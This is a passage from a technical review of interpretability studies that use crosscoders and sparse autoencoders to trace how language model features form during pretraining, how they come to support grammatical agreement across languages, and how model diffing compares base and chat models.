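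Much of the drop in the birth rate comes from dividing births by time. Each of the first two periods contains a single pair of checkpoints, and the second gap is nine times as long as the first, so the rate would fall ninefold even if both pairs had the same number of births. Births per pair also fell, by a factor of about 8 in the smaller model and 5 in the larger one. Matching separately trained dictionaries produces some false births at every comparison, which raises the apparent rate most where the gap is shortest. A feature that forms at step 15,000 and disappears by step 35,000 would be missed, because there is no checkpoint between steps 10,000 and 40,000.

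The first comparison also differs from the others because it compares a partly trained network with a random one, so we should expect many new features. The comparison includes no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so these features could have formed at step 100 or at step 900. They are therefore not evidence for or against a wave that starts around step 1,000. The crosscoders can't date the start of that wave exactly either, because Pythia's checkpoints jump from step 512 to 1,000 and then to 2,000.

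### What the network learns before the wave

The loss falls rapidly during the first 1,000 steps, when few emergent features have formed. Ge and colleagues think the network is mostly learning how often each token occurs and how often each token follows each other token. There is a limit to how much these frequencies can lower the loss. For example, if "San" were followed by "Francisco" half the time and "Diego" half the time, a model that looked only at the previous token could not get its average loss on the token after "San" below ln 2, or about 0.69.

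To test this idea, they estimated the true frequencies from 10 million tokens and compared them with the model's predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. The divergence quickly dropped to a low value for both single tokens and pairs, while the training loss approached the lowest value that such frequencies allow. They call this the statistical learning phase and the period after it the feature learning phase.

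Their second piece of evidence is about how the features share the available space. For each feature *i* at a checkpoint, they compute

*D*ᵢ = ‖*d*ᵢ‖² / ∑ⱼ (*u*ᵢ·*d*ⱼ)²

where *d*ᵢ is the feature's direction at that checkpoint and *u*ᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The sum includes the feature itself. *D*ᵢ measures how much of a dimension the feature has to itself. For three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, each has *D* = 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and the total is 2, which is the full dimension of the plane. For two directions only 30 degrees apart, each has *D* = 1/(1 + 0.75), or 0.57. The total is 1.14, so they use the plane badly.

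In both models, the total fell and then rose around the time of the wave. In the largest crosscoder, it reached about 70% of the activation's 768 dimensions. Ge and colleagues suggest that the initialisation features get squeezed together to make room for the emergent ones.

The frequency results are good evidence of what the model's early predictions were like, but they don't rule out that it was also learning other things. A crosscoder might also miss short-lived features. A feature that exists only from step 128 to step 512 helps to reconstruct just three of the 32 checkpoints, so including it in the dictionary does little to reduce the training loss. This is less of a problem for Xu and colleagues, who fitted an autoencoder to each early checkpoint in turn. The early features they found were either token-level or too noisy to interpret, which supports the idea of two phases, at least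 for features that a person can recognise.

### From single tokens to broader concepts

Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level features from concept-level features, which respond to a range of related tokens. One of their concept-level examples is active on both "authentication" and "getRole()", which relate to user accounts. Features that cover different forms of one word, such as "utilize" and "utilizing", fall between the two.

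They sorted a random sample of 256 features by how their top examples changed during training. Some features responded to the same token throughout. Others shifted from one token to another or to a broader concept. Still others began as noise and later came to respond to a token or a concept. In the published examples, concept-level features are taking shape at checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 11,000. Bayazit and colleagues saw a similar shift from specific tokens to groups such as nouns formed from verbs, and it continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

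Ge and colleagues tested the link between timing and complexity on 100 randomly chosen emergent features. Claude Sonnet 4 rated each feature's complexity from its ten strongest examples, on a scale from 1, for a single word, to 5, for varied contexts with a common theme. Features that peaked later tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.309 (*p* = 0.002).

A correlation of this size means peak time accounts for about 10% of the variation in the ratings. With 100 features, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.48. The tendency is therefore probably real but weak, and many simple features must peak late. The test also uses the time when a feature is strongest, which can be long after it first appears.

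A clearer order emerged when they picked out features of known types from the 6.9-billion-parameter model:

- Previous-token features depend on the token just before the current one. To qualify, a feature's top 20 examples had to have mostly the same preceding token but different current tokens.
- Induction features help the model continue a repeated sequence. If "Mrs Dursley" has already occurred in a passage, such a feature is active on the next "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" more likely. It must be inactive on the first "Mrs".
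- Context-sensitive features are active on a large number of tokens within a few passages and rarely elsewhere.

Previous-token features arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction and context-sensitive features arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. It makes sense that previous-token features came before induction features, because earlier research found that the attention mechanism for induction relies on a simpler one that looks up the previous token. However, the rules for identifying these feature types are strict and select only a small part of the dictionary.

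### Features that replace one another in a task

Ge and colleagues also looked at which features the 160-million-parameter model uses for subject–verb agreement at each stage of training. They used integrated gradients to estimate each feature's importance on 1,000 examples of each of four sentence types. In one type, a phrase separates the subject from the verb, as in "The teachers near the desk are".

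For these sentences, features for plural nouns appeared first, including one specific to plural subjects. A feature active on compound subjects and on descriptions that follow a noun, such as "who enter the short program", appeared next. Two features that mark the end of such a description, where the model needs to retrieve the subject, appeared last, and the later of the two was more accurate. The top-ranked feature alternated among the three later features during training, so the model's way of solving the task kept changing.

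To check the estimates, they removed the 1 to 500 most important features, and separately kept only those features and removed the rest. At checkpoints throughout training, removing a few dozen features was enough to disrupt the model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to restore it. This is solid evidence that these features matter for agreement. However, each test changed only one layer, so the kept features relied heavily on the rest of the network to restore performance. In a harder task, where the model has to work out which of two people receives something, removing the top features greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those features didn't restore it.

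### Is formation sudden or gradual?

Ge and colleagues measured how long each emergent feature took to go from its first appearance to its peak. The times varied widely, with some features appearing abruptly and others building up slowly.

Xu and colleagues found mostly gradual formation, using what they call a progress measure. They take the 25 tokens, each in its own passage, that activate a feature most strongly at the final checkpoint. They then go back to an earlier checkpoint *t*, compute the activations for the same 25 tokens, and compare them:

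*M*(*t*) = average similarity of the 25 activations − average similarity of random activations

Similarity here means cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs. If the average similarity is 0.8 among the 25 activations and 0.3 among random ones, *M* is 0.5. This version of the measure needs a dictionary only at the final checkpoint, so it doesn't depend on a feature keeping its identity across the series of autoencoders. A second version, which compares feature strengths instead of activations, gave similar trends.

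The measure was high from the start for token-level features, but for concept-level features it started lower, rose smoothly and then levelled off. The starting values reflect how often the same token repeats among a feature's examples. A feature whose 25 examples all contain "century" starts with nearly identical activations. If 10 examples contain "utilizing" and 15 contain "utilized", 150 of the 300 pairs match. Xu and colleagues caution that such repetition inflates the measure.

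A smooth curve for the average doesn't mean that each token's activation changed smoothly. Suppose the 25 activations are unrelated at first, and each one jumps into a common cluster at a different time. The measure would still climb steadily, with 15% of the pairs similar when 10 activations have joined and 63% when 20 have. The measure also starts from the features of the finished model, so it leaves out any that formed and later disappeared.

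Crosscoders can err in the other direction and make a gradual change look sudden. Ge and colleagues describe three features that are all active on long stretches of repeated text. Each exists for only part of the run, appearing and vanishing abruptly, and their periods don't overlap. They searched dictionaries of every size for features with a direction close to one of these three:

| Features in the dictionary | Features for repeated text over the whole run |
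|---|---|
| 6,144 | 3 |
| 12,288 | 4 |
| 24,576 | 6 |
| 49,152 | 7 |
| 98,304 | 8 |

At almost every checkpoint after step 2,000, exactly one of these features was present, whatever the dictionary size. The network therefore seems to have had one concept throughout, which larger dictionaries split into more features, each covering part of training. Ge and colleagues think the set of tokens that activate the concept shifted slightly during training. The sparsity penalty can explain why one feature replaces another abruptly. The penalty is higher for using two similar features at one checkpoint than for using one, so the crosscoder switches to the new feature as soon as it fits better. Such splits are rare, but they are a reason to check whether a feature that appears suddenly also does so in a smaller dictionary, and whether a similar feature vanishes at the same time. The two phrase-ending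 features in the agreement task may be an example of such a split.

How sudden a feature's growth looks also depends on the time axis. Growth from step 1,000 to step 10,000 takes up 6% of the training run, so it looks like a jump on a linear scale. On the logarithmic scale that Xu and colleagues use, the same growth covers about a fifth of the distance from step 1 to the end. Features can therefore appear in a wave early in training even if each one grows smoothly.

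### Directions keep turning after meanings settle

Xu et al. and Stecher et al. both found that a feature's direction takes longer to settle than the set of tokens that activate it. When Xu et al. compared each direction with its final version, the similarity was low at first, then rose quickly and levelled off late in training. Many directions kept moving after the examples that activated the feature most strongly had stopped changing.

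In the crosscoders, most feature directions turned by nearly 90 degrees around step 1,000 and then turned more slowly, so the directions just after that step already resembled the final ones. The early turn may be weak evidence of change in the network. An emergent feature barely exists before step 1,000, so its direction there may be close to arbitrary, and two random directions in 768 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.04. The slower turning afterwards is better evidence, because the features are strong by then.

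A direction can change during training while its meaning stays the same, because later layers depend on how the direction relates to their own weights, and those weights also change. Suppose "plural" points along (1, 0) and "past tense" along (0, 1). If training rotates both by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and rotates the weights applied to them in the same way, the network's output stays the same.

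Stecher and colleagues tested whether the turning of feature directions matters. In a finished model, they took about 50 features that had lasted through most of training and replaced their final directions with those from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) in the 160-million-parameter model and 0.61 in the larger one. Removing the features altogether raised it by less, 0.90 and 0.52. So the old directions didn't help the finished model, even though the features were already active on much the same tokens at step 1,000.

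### Do the earliest features matter most?

Stecher and colleagues call these long-lasting features persistent carriers and present them as a scaffold around which the other features organise. Each carrier has a lineage that is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. There are 51 carriers in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. By step 1,000, 73% of the carriers in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were already present, and about a third were weakly active in the untrained network.

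Fifty is not the total number of features that persist. In the smaller model, 43% of the quarter of features with the broadest activity at step 1,000 could be traced to the end of training. If that quarter is drawn from all 3,198 features active then, as the methods section indicates, about 340 of them survived. An appendix lists further criteria for carriers, including that a feature must be broad enough to cover the tokens of at least ten others. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the crosscoders, in which most emergent features persist.

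The definition also favours early features. A carrier that is stable in four of the six checkpoints must have formed by step 40,000. The strictest rule requires stability in all six, including the one at step 1,000, so every carrier that meets it must be present by then. The paper treats this guaranteed result as support for early formation.

To measure how much the carriers matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them from all four layers at once and recorded the rise in loss. For comparison, they did the same with a group of equally broad features that didn't persist and a group of "leaves", which are features that don't cover the tokens of any others. They chose leaves that were active about as often as the carriers. The table shows the added loss in nats, with 95% confidence intervals.

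| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, the intervals for the first two groups overlap widely. Because both groups were tested on the same text, this overlap doesn't rule out a difference, but the paper gives no interval for the difference itself. The paper describes the carriers as about 91 times as important as the leaves, but that ratio comes from dividing by an effect indistinguishable from zero. In the larger model, the same ratio is about 2.

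In the larger model, carriers are clearly distinct from both other groups. Unexpectedly, removing the leaves, which were meant to provide a baseline near zero, did more damage than removing the broad features that didn't persist. Something other than breadth and persistence must affect the result.

The carriers that most affect the loss are also hard to interpret. In the smaller model, 19 of the 51 have poor labels, and many of these respond to fragments of characters or to encoding errors. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, with an interval from 0.06 to 2.55, while removing the 32 with better labels raised it by 0.001. By this measure, nearly all of the scaffold's importance lies in features that look like by-products of how the text is divided into tokens, although the paper argues that the scaffold is more than that.

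The autoencoders had very little training. Each had 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions (49,152 features for the smaller model) and trained on 4,000 batches of 64 activations, or about 5 activations per feature. Koriagin and colleagues needed around 1,250 distinct activations per feature. At the last layer of the smaller model, replacing the activations with their reconstructions harmed the model more than replacing them with a constant average. The baseline for the ablations appears to include these reconstructions, so the experiment measured the carriers' importance in an already damaged model.

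In the paper's favour, Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with other seeds and more training data. The number of carriers changed by at most 12% across seeds, and the gap between carriers and other broad features appeared every time in the larger model. Early, broad features may well matter more than later ones, but the evidence for a scaffold is preliminary.

They also tried to predict at step 1,000 which features would become carriers, using properties such as how broadly each feature was active. Given one future carrier and one other feature, the predictor ranked the carrier higher about four times in five. But carriers are so rare that only 4 of the 37 features it rated most likely in the smaller model were carriers.

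### Late changes and other models

Features can also change substantially after the early wave. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's overall loss kept improving. A lack of autoencoder training data probably didn't cause the drop, because when Stecher and colleagues used ten times as much data for that layer at the end of the model's training, they found 38 active features instead of 37. Measurements made without autoencoders also showed that the activations came to vary along far fewer directions. The last layer of the 410-million-parameter model showed no such collapse. The seven checkpoints were too few to show how quickly the collapse happened.

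Nearly all of these results come from Pythia models, which share much of their training setup, so finding a wave at step 1,000 in two of them doesn't establish a general rule. Of the three studies, only the one by Xu and colleagues tested another family, using two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained on different text. The overall pattern was similar, except that the progress measure dipped early in the smaller model. Its activations briefly became almost parallel, so random activations had a similarity close to 1, which left the measure almost no room to rise above zero.

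The Stanford models would also allow a better test of how sudden the wave is. They have a checkpoint every 50 steps between steps 100 and 2,000, while Pythia has only five checkpoints in that range. A crosscoder trained on the Stanford checkpoints could show whether features in a different model family start forming together, and whether this takes 50 steps or 1,000.

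## How do features come to support a particular ability?

A network can contain a feature long before it uses that feature for a particular task. For example, a direction for plural nouns might form early in training, but later layers might not use it to choose between "is" and "are" until thousands of steps afterwards. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured how much each crosscoder feature contributes to subject–verb agreement at different checkpoints.

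### Choosing the checkpoints

Each crosscoder covers only two or three checkpoints, so the results depend on which ones the researchers picked. They chose checkpoints where grammar scores or activations were changing quickly, as well as the final checkpoint of each model. BLOOM, unlike Pythia and OLMo, is multilingual.

| Model | Tokens seen at the chosen checkpoints | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | 8 of 16 |
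| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | 8 of 16 |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | 12 of 24 |

For each model, they trained a crosscoder on every pair of neighbouring checkpoints and another on the last three together. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and trained on 400 million tokens from the model's own pretraining data or, for BLOOM, from web pages in the same ten languages and proportions.

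The added loss was mostly below 0.2 but was higher for later checkpoints. In the three-checkpoint crosscoder for Pythia, it rose from 0.03 at 1 billion tokens to 0.54 at the end of training. The corresponding crosscoder for OLMo reached 0.43 at the end. Bayazit and colleagues attribute the low early values to the high loss that a barely trained model already has. Still, the crosscoders leave out more of what the finished models use than of what the earlier ones use, so the results may omit some features that matter for agreement late in training.

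### Measuring a feature's contribution

Each test item is the opening of a sentence, with one correct and one incorrect next token. After "The octopi", for example, "have" is correct and "has" is incorrect. The score for an item is

*m* = ln *p*(incorrect) − ln *p*(correct)

and it is negative when the model favours the correct token. A feature's indirect effect (IE) is the change in this score when researchers set the feature's strength to zero:

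IE = *m*(feature removed) − *m*(feature present)

Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" a probability of 0.2, so *m* is ln(0.2/0.6), or −1.10. If removing a feature changes both probabilities to 0.4, *m* rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 1.10. A positive effect means the feature favoured the correct verb form, and a negative effect means it favoured the incorrect one.

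Like Marks and colleagues, Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects with integrated gradients. Removing a feature changes its strength from *f* to zero, so the estimate is −*f* times the average slope of *m* between those two values. They averaged the estimates over the test items and set averages below 0.1 to zero.

To compare checkpoints, they introduced the Relative Indirect Effect, or RelIE. It is each checkpoint's share of the feature's total absolute effect:

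RelIE(*t*) = |IE(*t*)| / (|IE(1)| + … + |IE(*T*)|)

One Pythia feature is active on plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Its RelIE values are 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Indirect effects of 0.05, 1.70 and 0.75, which add up to 2.50, would give these shares. Effects ten times smaller would give the same shares, as would changing the last effect to −0.75, because RelIE ignores sign and overall size. The researchers therefore picked out the features with the largest indirect effects before comparing their shares.

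The relative decoder norm answers a different question. At checkpoint *t*, a feature of strength *f* adds *f* *d*(*t*) to the reconstruction. If *g*(*t*) is the slope of the score with respect to the activation, then for small changes

IE(*t*) ≈ −*f* (*d*(*t*)·*g*(*t*))

The decoder norm measures only the length of *d*(*t*), while the slope *g*(*t*) depends on every layer between the feature and the output. If a network has a feature at both checkpoints but relies on it more at the later one, the direction could have length 1 at both, giving a relative decoder norm of 0.5, while its dot product with the slope goes from −0.2 to −0.8, giving the later checkpoint a RelIE of 0.8.

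RelIE can also rise only because the model becomes more confident. Suppose a feature supplies half of the model's preference for the correct verb at both checkpoints, and that preference is four times as large at the second. The second checkpoint's share is again 0.8, although the feature's proportional contribution to the preference has not changed.

### Checking the measure by ablation

To test RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues took the ten most important features for each of four sentence types and removed them one at a time. For each feature, they divided the damage at the later checkpoint by the damage at the earlier one, then checked whether RelIE and the relative decoder norm ranked the features in the same order as this ratio. The table gives the average rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical.

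| Model | RelIE | Relative decoder norm |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.945 | 0.787 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.952 | 0.843 |

RelIE did better than the decoder norm in 20 of the 24 comparisons. The gap was largest in the comparison of Pythia's two earliest checkpoints on sentences such as "The granddaughters of every customer", where the correlation was 0.934 for RelIE and 0.316 for the decoder norm. The decoder norm was therefore a poor guide to how much the model used a feature at that stage. RelIE had an advantage in this test, though, because it estimates the same ablation effects. The high correlations confirm that integrated gradients gives good estimates here, but they don't establish whether the features are the right units to ablate.

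### From word endings to groups of nouns

The researchers labelled the features by reading the passages that activated them most, without seeing the RelIE values. Many of the features that were important early in Pythia's training responded to particular words or word endings, while later ones tended to respond to grammatical groups of words. The table shows RelIE values for five of the labelled features.

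| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy on agreement was about the same after 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Among the 100 most important features, the strongest mattered at both checkpoints, but many others mattered almost exclusively at one. The network therefore kept changing how it handled agreement after its accuracy had levelled off. Ge and colleagues found similar evidence using crosscoders, with different features being the most important for agreement at different points in training.

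The shift towards grammar is less clear in the full lists of labels. Of the nine top Pythia features specific to the final checkpoint, two respond to line breaks, three respond to names, and one has no label. The test sentences contain no line breaks, so "detects newlines" can't describe how those features affect agreement. A feature's label is based on its strongest activations in ordinary text, but its indirect effect may come from much weaker activations in the test sentences.

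OLMo doesn't fit the pattern either. Its feature for nouns formed from verbs has all of its effect at 4 billion tokens, the earliest of the three checkpoints compared, whereas the similar Pythia feature has most of its effect at the last checkpoint. Several of OLMo's late features respond to line breaks. OLMo also gains broader features, including one for plural nouns that describe people's jobs or attributes, but the two models don't acquire the same kinds of feature in the same order.

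Some features seem to stop mattering and then matter again. One for the word "man" has RelIE values of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at three checkpoints. Perhaps the network changed its method twice, or the crosscoder assigned the concept to another feature at the middle checkpoint. RelIE can't distinguish these explanations because it is computed for each feature separately.

Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that choosing other checkpoints could lead to different conclusions, and that features from very early checkpoints are hard to interpret. They also caution that labelling is subjective, that grammar benchmarks cover a narrow range of language, and that gradient estimates don't guarantee a causal effect. A readable label may also impose a human category that doesn't match the network's own divisions.

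### Do languages come to share features?

BLOOM makes it possible to ask whether a model learns agreement once for all its languages or separately for each. At 6 billion tokens, some of the important features work in a single language, such as one for the main verb of an English sentence. Others cover several. A feature for the concept of a boss responds to "chief", "jefe" and "chefe", and matters at all three of the later checkpoints. (The researchers think it ranks highly because the test sentences mention bosses so often.)

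In a crosscoder, a feature has the same strength on a given input at every checkpoint, so a feature that is active only on English text can't later become active on French. If the network merges two language-specific concepts, the narrow features' effects weaken in the crosscoder and a broader feature's effect grows.

Bayazit and colleagues measured sharing by finding the ten most important features for each of six languages and counting how many each pair of languages had in common. For number agreement, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared a moderate number of these features at 6 billion tokens, slightly fewer at 55 billion and considerably more at 341 billion. Accuracy was similar at the last two checkpoints, so sharing increased without a matching gain in performance.

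This late increase is weaker evidence of shared grammar than it appears from the counts. At least seven of the features specific to the 341-billion-token checkpoint are on both the English and French lists. Two respond to punctuation or brackets, and the other five have no label. A plural-noun feature active in all six languages has 83% of its effect at the 6-billion-token checkpoint. Some grammatical sharing therefore came early and then lost importance, which doesn't fit a simple progression from separate languages to a common grammar.

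Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages. Most of the important Hindi features responded only to Hindi, including its possessive markers and its verb endings for completed or habitual actions. Many of the features Hindi did share were for punctuation. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the more complex agreement systems of the two languages may keep their features separate. In Hindi, for instance, a verb may agree with its subject or its object depending on the aspect. Other possible causes are the difference in script and the amount of data. Hindi made up about 2% of the training text and French about 15%. The crosscoder was trained on text with the same proportions, which included only about 8 million tokens of Hindi, so it may have missed broader features that rarely appeared in the Hindi text.

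*How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025) found a similar sequence in Japanese and English using a different method. The study, mentioned earlier under its other title, *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, analysed six separately trained autoencoders. The autoencoders used the middle layer and equal amounts of Japanese and English Wikipedia text. For each feature, the researchers collected up to 50 of the texts that activated it most. They classed the feature as English or Japanese if at least 90% of these texts were in that language, and as mixed otherwise.

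Most features were mixed at first, then more became specific to one language, and finally the mixed share rose again. The early and late mixed features are quite different. The examples from step 100 look random, and a feature that responds at random will usually count as mixed when there are equal amounts of text in the two languages. At the end of training, one mixed feature was active where a writer defines a term, in either language, and another was active on descriptions of a substance's colour or smell.

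Inaba and colleagues also read the examples for 100 features at each checkpoint. Features that responded to a single token became more common up to the middle of training, and features that responded to a broader concept became more common after that. At step 10,000, one feature responded to "known" in phrases such as "also known as", and another to the Japanese word for equipment. With only 100 features per checkpoint, the percentage of each type has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so the general trend is more reliable than small differences between checkpoints. The researchers note that sorting features by hand is subjective and that they studied only one model.

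With separate dictionaries, they can't show that a particular English feature merged with a particular Japanese feature. They also ran no ablations to see which features the model used. But their method doesn't rely on a crosscoder to decide which features are shared, so the broad agreement between the two studies makes it less likely that the sequence is an artifact of crosscoders.

### When the outputs lag behind the activations

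Accuracy and indirect effects both depend on the model's outputs. If the network learns to represent a subject's number before it can use that information to choose a verb, both measures will detect the representation too late. He et al. examined this delay by studying the unembedding matrix, which they call the readout.

The score of a token is *h*·*w*, where *h* is the last-layer activation and *w* is the token's row in the readout. Between two checkpoints, it changes by

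Δ*h*·*w* + *h*·Δ*w* + Δ*h*·Δ*w*

The change can come from the activation, the row or both together, and the score alone doesn't reveal which.

Suppose the activation vector *h* is (1, 1) after a plural subject and (1, −1) after a singular one. The second coordinate shows whether the subject is singular or plural, so a linear probe can read this perfectly. The model chooses "are" over "is" when the dot product of *h* with the output matrix's row for "are" minus its row for "is" is positive. If this difference is (−0.5, 0.1), the dot products are −0.4 and −0.6, so the model chooses "is" both times and gets half the answers right, the same as guessing. If training changes the difference to (−0.5, 1) but leaves the activations unchanged, the dot products become 0.5 and −1.5, and both answers are correct.

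To track the readout, He and colleagues fitted crosscoders to its rows instead of to activations, a method they call parameter-trajectory crosscoding. They then combined six measures of change, including how much the decoder norms changed and how far the directions turned, into a single score. The score is high only when several kinds of change happen together.

In all three Pythia models, the score stood out most between steps 512 and about 1,600, which is 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. As a check, the researchers shifted the six measures in time independently. Few or none of the shifted versions scored as high (*p* = 0.005 for the 160-million and one-billion-parameter models, and 0.04 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one). Of 21 dictionaries with different settings, 20 gave the same window. The method fixed the window's width in advance, so the results show when the reorganisation happened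 but not that it was this brief. OLMo-2-7B's score peaked at a similar stage, 1–3% of the way through its main pretraining phase, but the peak didn't stand out clearly from the shifted versions (*p* = 0.12).

The histories of individual readout features are less reliable. In the main dictionary for the one-billion-parameter model, 24% of features were strong early and then decayed. When the researchers fitted a new dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02%.

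The rows also became organised by meaning around this time. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues trained probes to recognise 35 word categories, such as animals, from the readout rows alone. Median probe accuracy rose from 50% (chance) before the model's training to 87% at the end. For 33 of the categories, accuracy rose most between steps 128 and 1,000.

### What the activations already encode

He and colleagues next compared the model's answers on agreement tests with those of a linear probe on its last-layer activations. They also decoded the same activations with readouts from other checkpoints, except the final one, and recorded the best result. The table shows percentage accuracy, where chance is 50%.

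| Model and sentence opening | Probe, untrained | Probe, step 512 | Model, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Model, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 60 | 93 | 50 | 49 | 100 |
| 6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 43 | 95 | 49 | 48 | 90 |
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 45 | 97 | 50 | 49 | 100 |
| 1B, "The judge by the street" | 53 | 98 | 48 | 48 | 93 |
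| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56 | 100 | 22 | 39 | 55 |

By step 512, the activations clearly encoded the subject's number, but the models' answers didn't reflect it. Slow development of the readout can't fully explain this, because readouts from other checkpoints did no better. The activations probably also had to change before the number could affect the choice of verb.

Ordinary next-token prediction provides more direct evidence of a slow readout. Combining the one-billion-parameter model's activations from step 256 with its readout from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats on Wikipedia text in nine languages. But only 2.3% of the predicted tokens were English, the main language of Pythia's training data. On the English text, the same swap raised the loss by 0.73 nats, and the best readout lowered it by only 0.05. The readout therefore seems to have lagged much less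 for English.

The probe's accuracy can also overstate what the model learned in training. In a test of identifying which of two people receives an object, the probe was already about 92% accurate on the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model. Much of the early gap on this test reflects input information that random weights preserve.

A choice can depend on a small part of the readout. He and colleagues decoded the one-billion-parameter model's activations from step 1,000 with the crosscoder's reconstruction of the final readout, which gave 90% accuracy on agreement. Removing eight features from the reconstruction lowered accuracy to 49%, while removing eight comparable features gave 93%. Keeping only the original eight gave 94%. With the same approach, they found no such small group for the task with two people. They tested the features on new sentences with the same verbs, so it is unclear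 whether these eight would also support agreement with other verbs.

### Changing how fast the readout learns

To test whether the readout's own learning affects the timing, He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million parameters from the same starting weights, on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, which sets how far its weights move at each step. For the fourth, they halved the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises to its peak. They then fitted crosscoders to the readout rows.

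| Readout learning rate | Warm-up (steps) | Median step at which features peak | Step of greatest change in norms | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1,430 | 128 | 2,048 | 3.41 |
| Normal | 1,430 | 64 | 1,024 | 3.38 |
| Normal | 715 | 64 | 1,024 | 3.35 |
| Four times | 1,430 | 32 | 512 | 3.37 |

A faster readout developed earlier and reduced the delay between activations and outputs. The researchers measured this delay on a simpler task than agreement, which was to predict how common the next token would be on a four-level scale. The outputs caught up with the probe by step 1,024 in every run except the one with the slowest readout, which took until step 2,048.

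Halving the warm-up left both timing measures unchanged, but most of the saved checkpoints were a factor of two apart, so a smaller shift could have gone unnoticed. The shorter warm-up also slightly reduced the early delay, so warm-up may have some effect.

At step 128, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 1.20 nats below the normal run and 2.08 nats below the run with the slowest readout, yet all four runs finished within 0.06 nats of one another. The early gaps were therefore a poor guide to the final losses. These are single runs of very small models, in which the readout holds about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be weaker in larger models.

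### How to read a date taken from behaviour

A rise in accuracy early in training shows when the model can express a distinction in its outputs, but the network may have encoded it earlier. For the simpler agreement sentences, the delay was short. The model's answers had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint after 512, so using accuracy to date the learning would be off by less than 1% of the run. That error hardly matters for a claim about the whole of pretraining, but it could reverse the order of two events in the first thousand steps.

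It also affects how to interpret RelIE. Pythia trains on 2 million tokens per step, so the checkpoint that Bayazit and colleagues label "1 billion tokens" is step 512. At that step, the one-billion-parameter model's answers in the agreement tests above were no better than chance. A general feature for plural subjects could already exist in the middle layer but have little indirect effect, because the rest of the network can't yet use it to choose a verb. Features for particular words may look more important than general ones partly because they affect the outputs sooner. Nobody has tested this directly, but one could train probes for plural subjects on the same middle-layer activations and compare their accuracy with the features' indirect effects.

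For early checkpoints, He and colleagues recommend reporting the model's own accuracy, a probe's accuracy alongside its value before training, and the results of decoding the same activations with other readouts. Later in training, the model's own readout is usually the best one or close to it, so dates estimated from behaviour become more reliable, though not for every task. At the end of training, a probe on the 6.9-billion-parameter model could still identify the subject's number almost perfectly in sentences like "The author that admires the senators", while the model preferred the correct verb only 75% of the time.

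## What does fine-tuning change, and is a feature that looks new really new?

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. This fine-tuning can turn a base model, which continues a text, into a chat model that answers questions and refuses some requests. A crosscoder can compare a model before and after fine-tuning as it compares two checkpoints, and researchers call this comparison model diffing.

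In the first such comparison, Lindsey and colleagues sorted features by relative decoder norm. Most belonged to both models, but some seemed to belong only to the base model or the chat model. If a feature's direction has almost no length in the base model, fine-tuning seems to have created the feature. Kissane and colleagues then trained a public crosscoder with 16,384 features on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature "chat-only" if its direction is at most a fifth as long in the base model as in the chat model. They counted 14,652 shared features in that crosscoder, 265 that looked exclusive to the chat model and 98 that looked exclusive to the base model. They suspected that many chat-only features represented concepts the base model already had.

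### Two ways a shared concept can look new

Minder and colleagues trace the problem to the L1 penalty. One error, which they call complete shrinkage, occurs when the shrinkage described earlier reduces a feature's direction to zero in the model where the concept is weaker. The base model's share of the concept then ends up in the reconstruction error.

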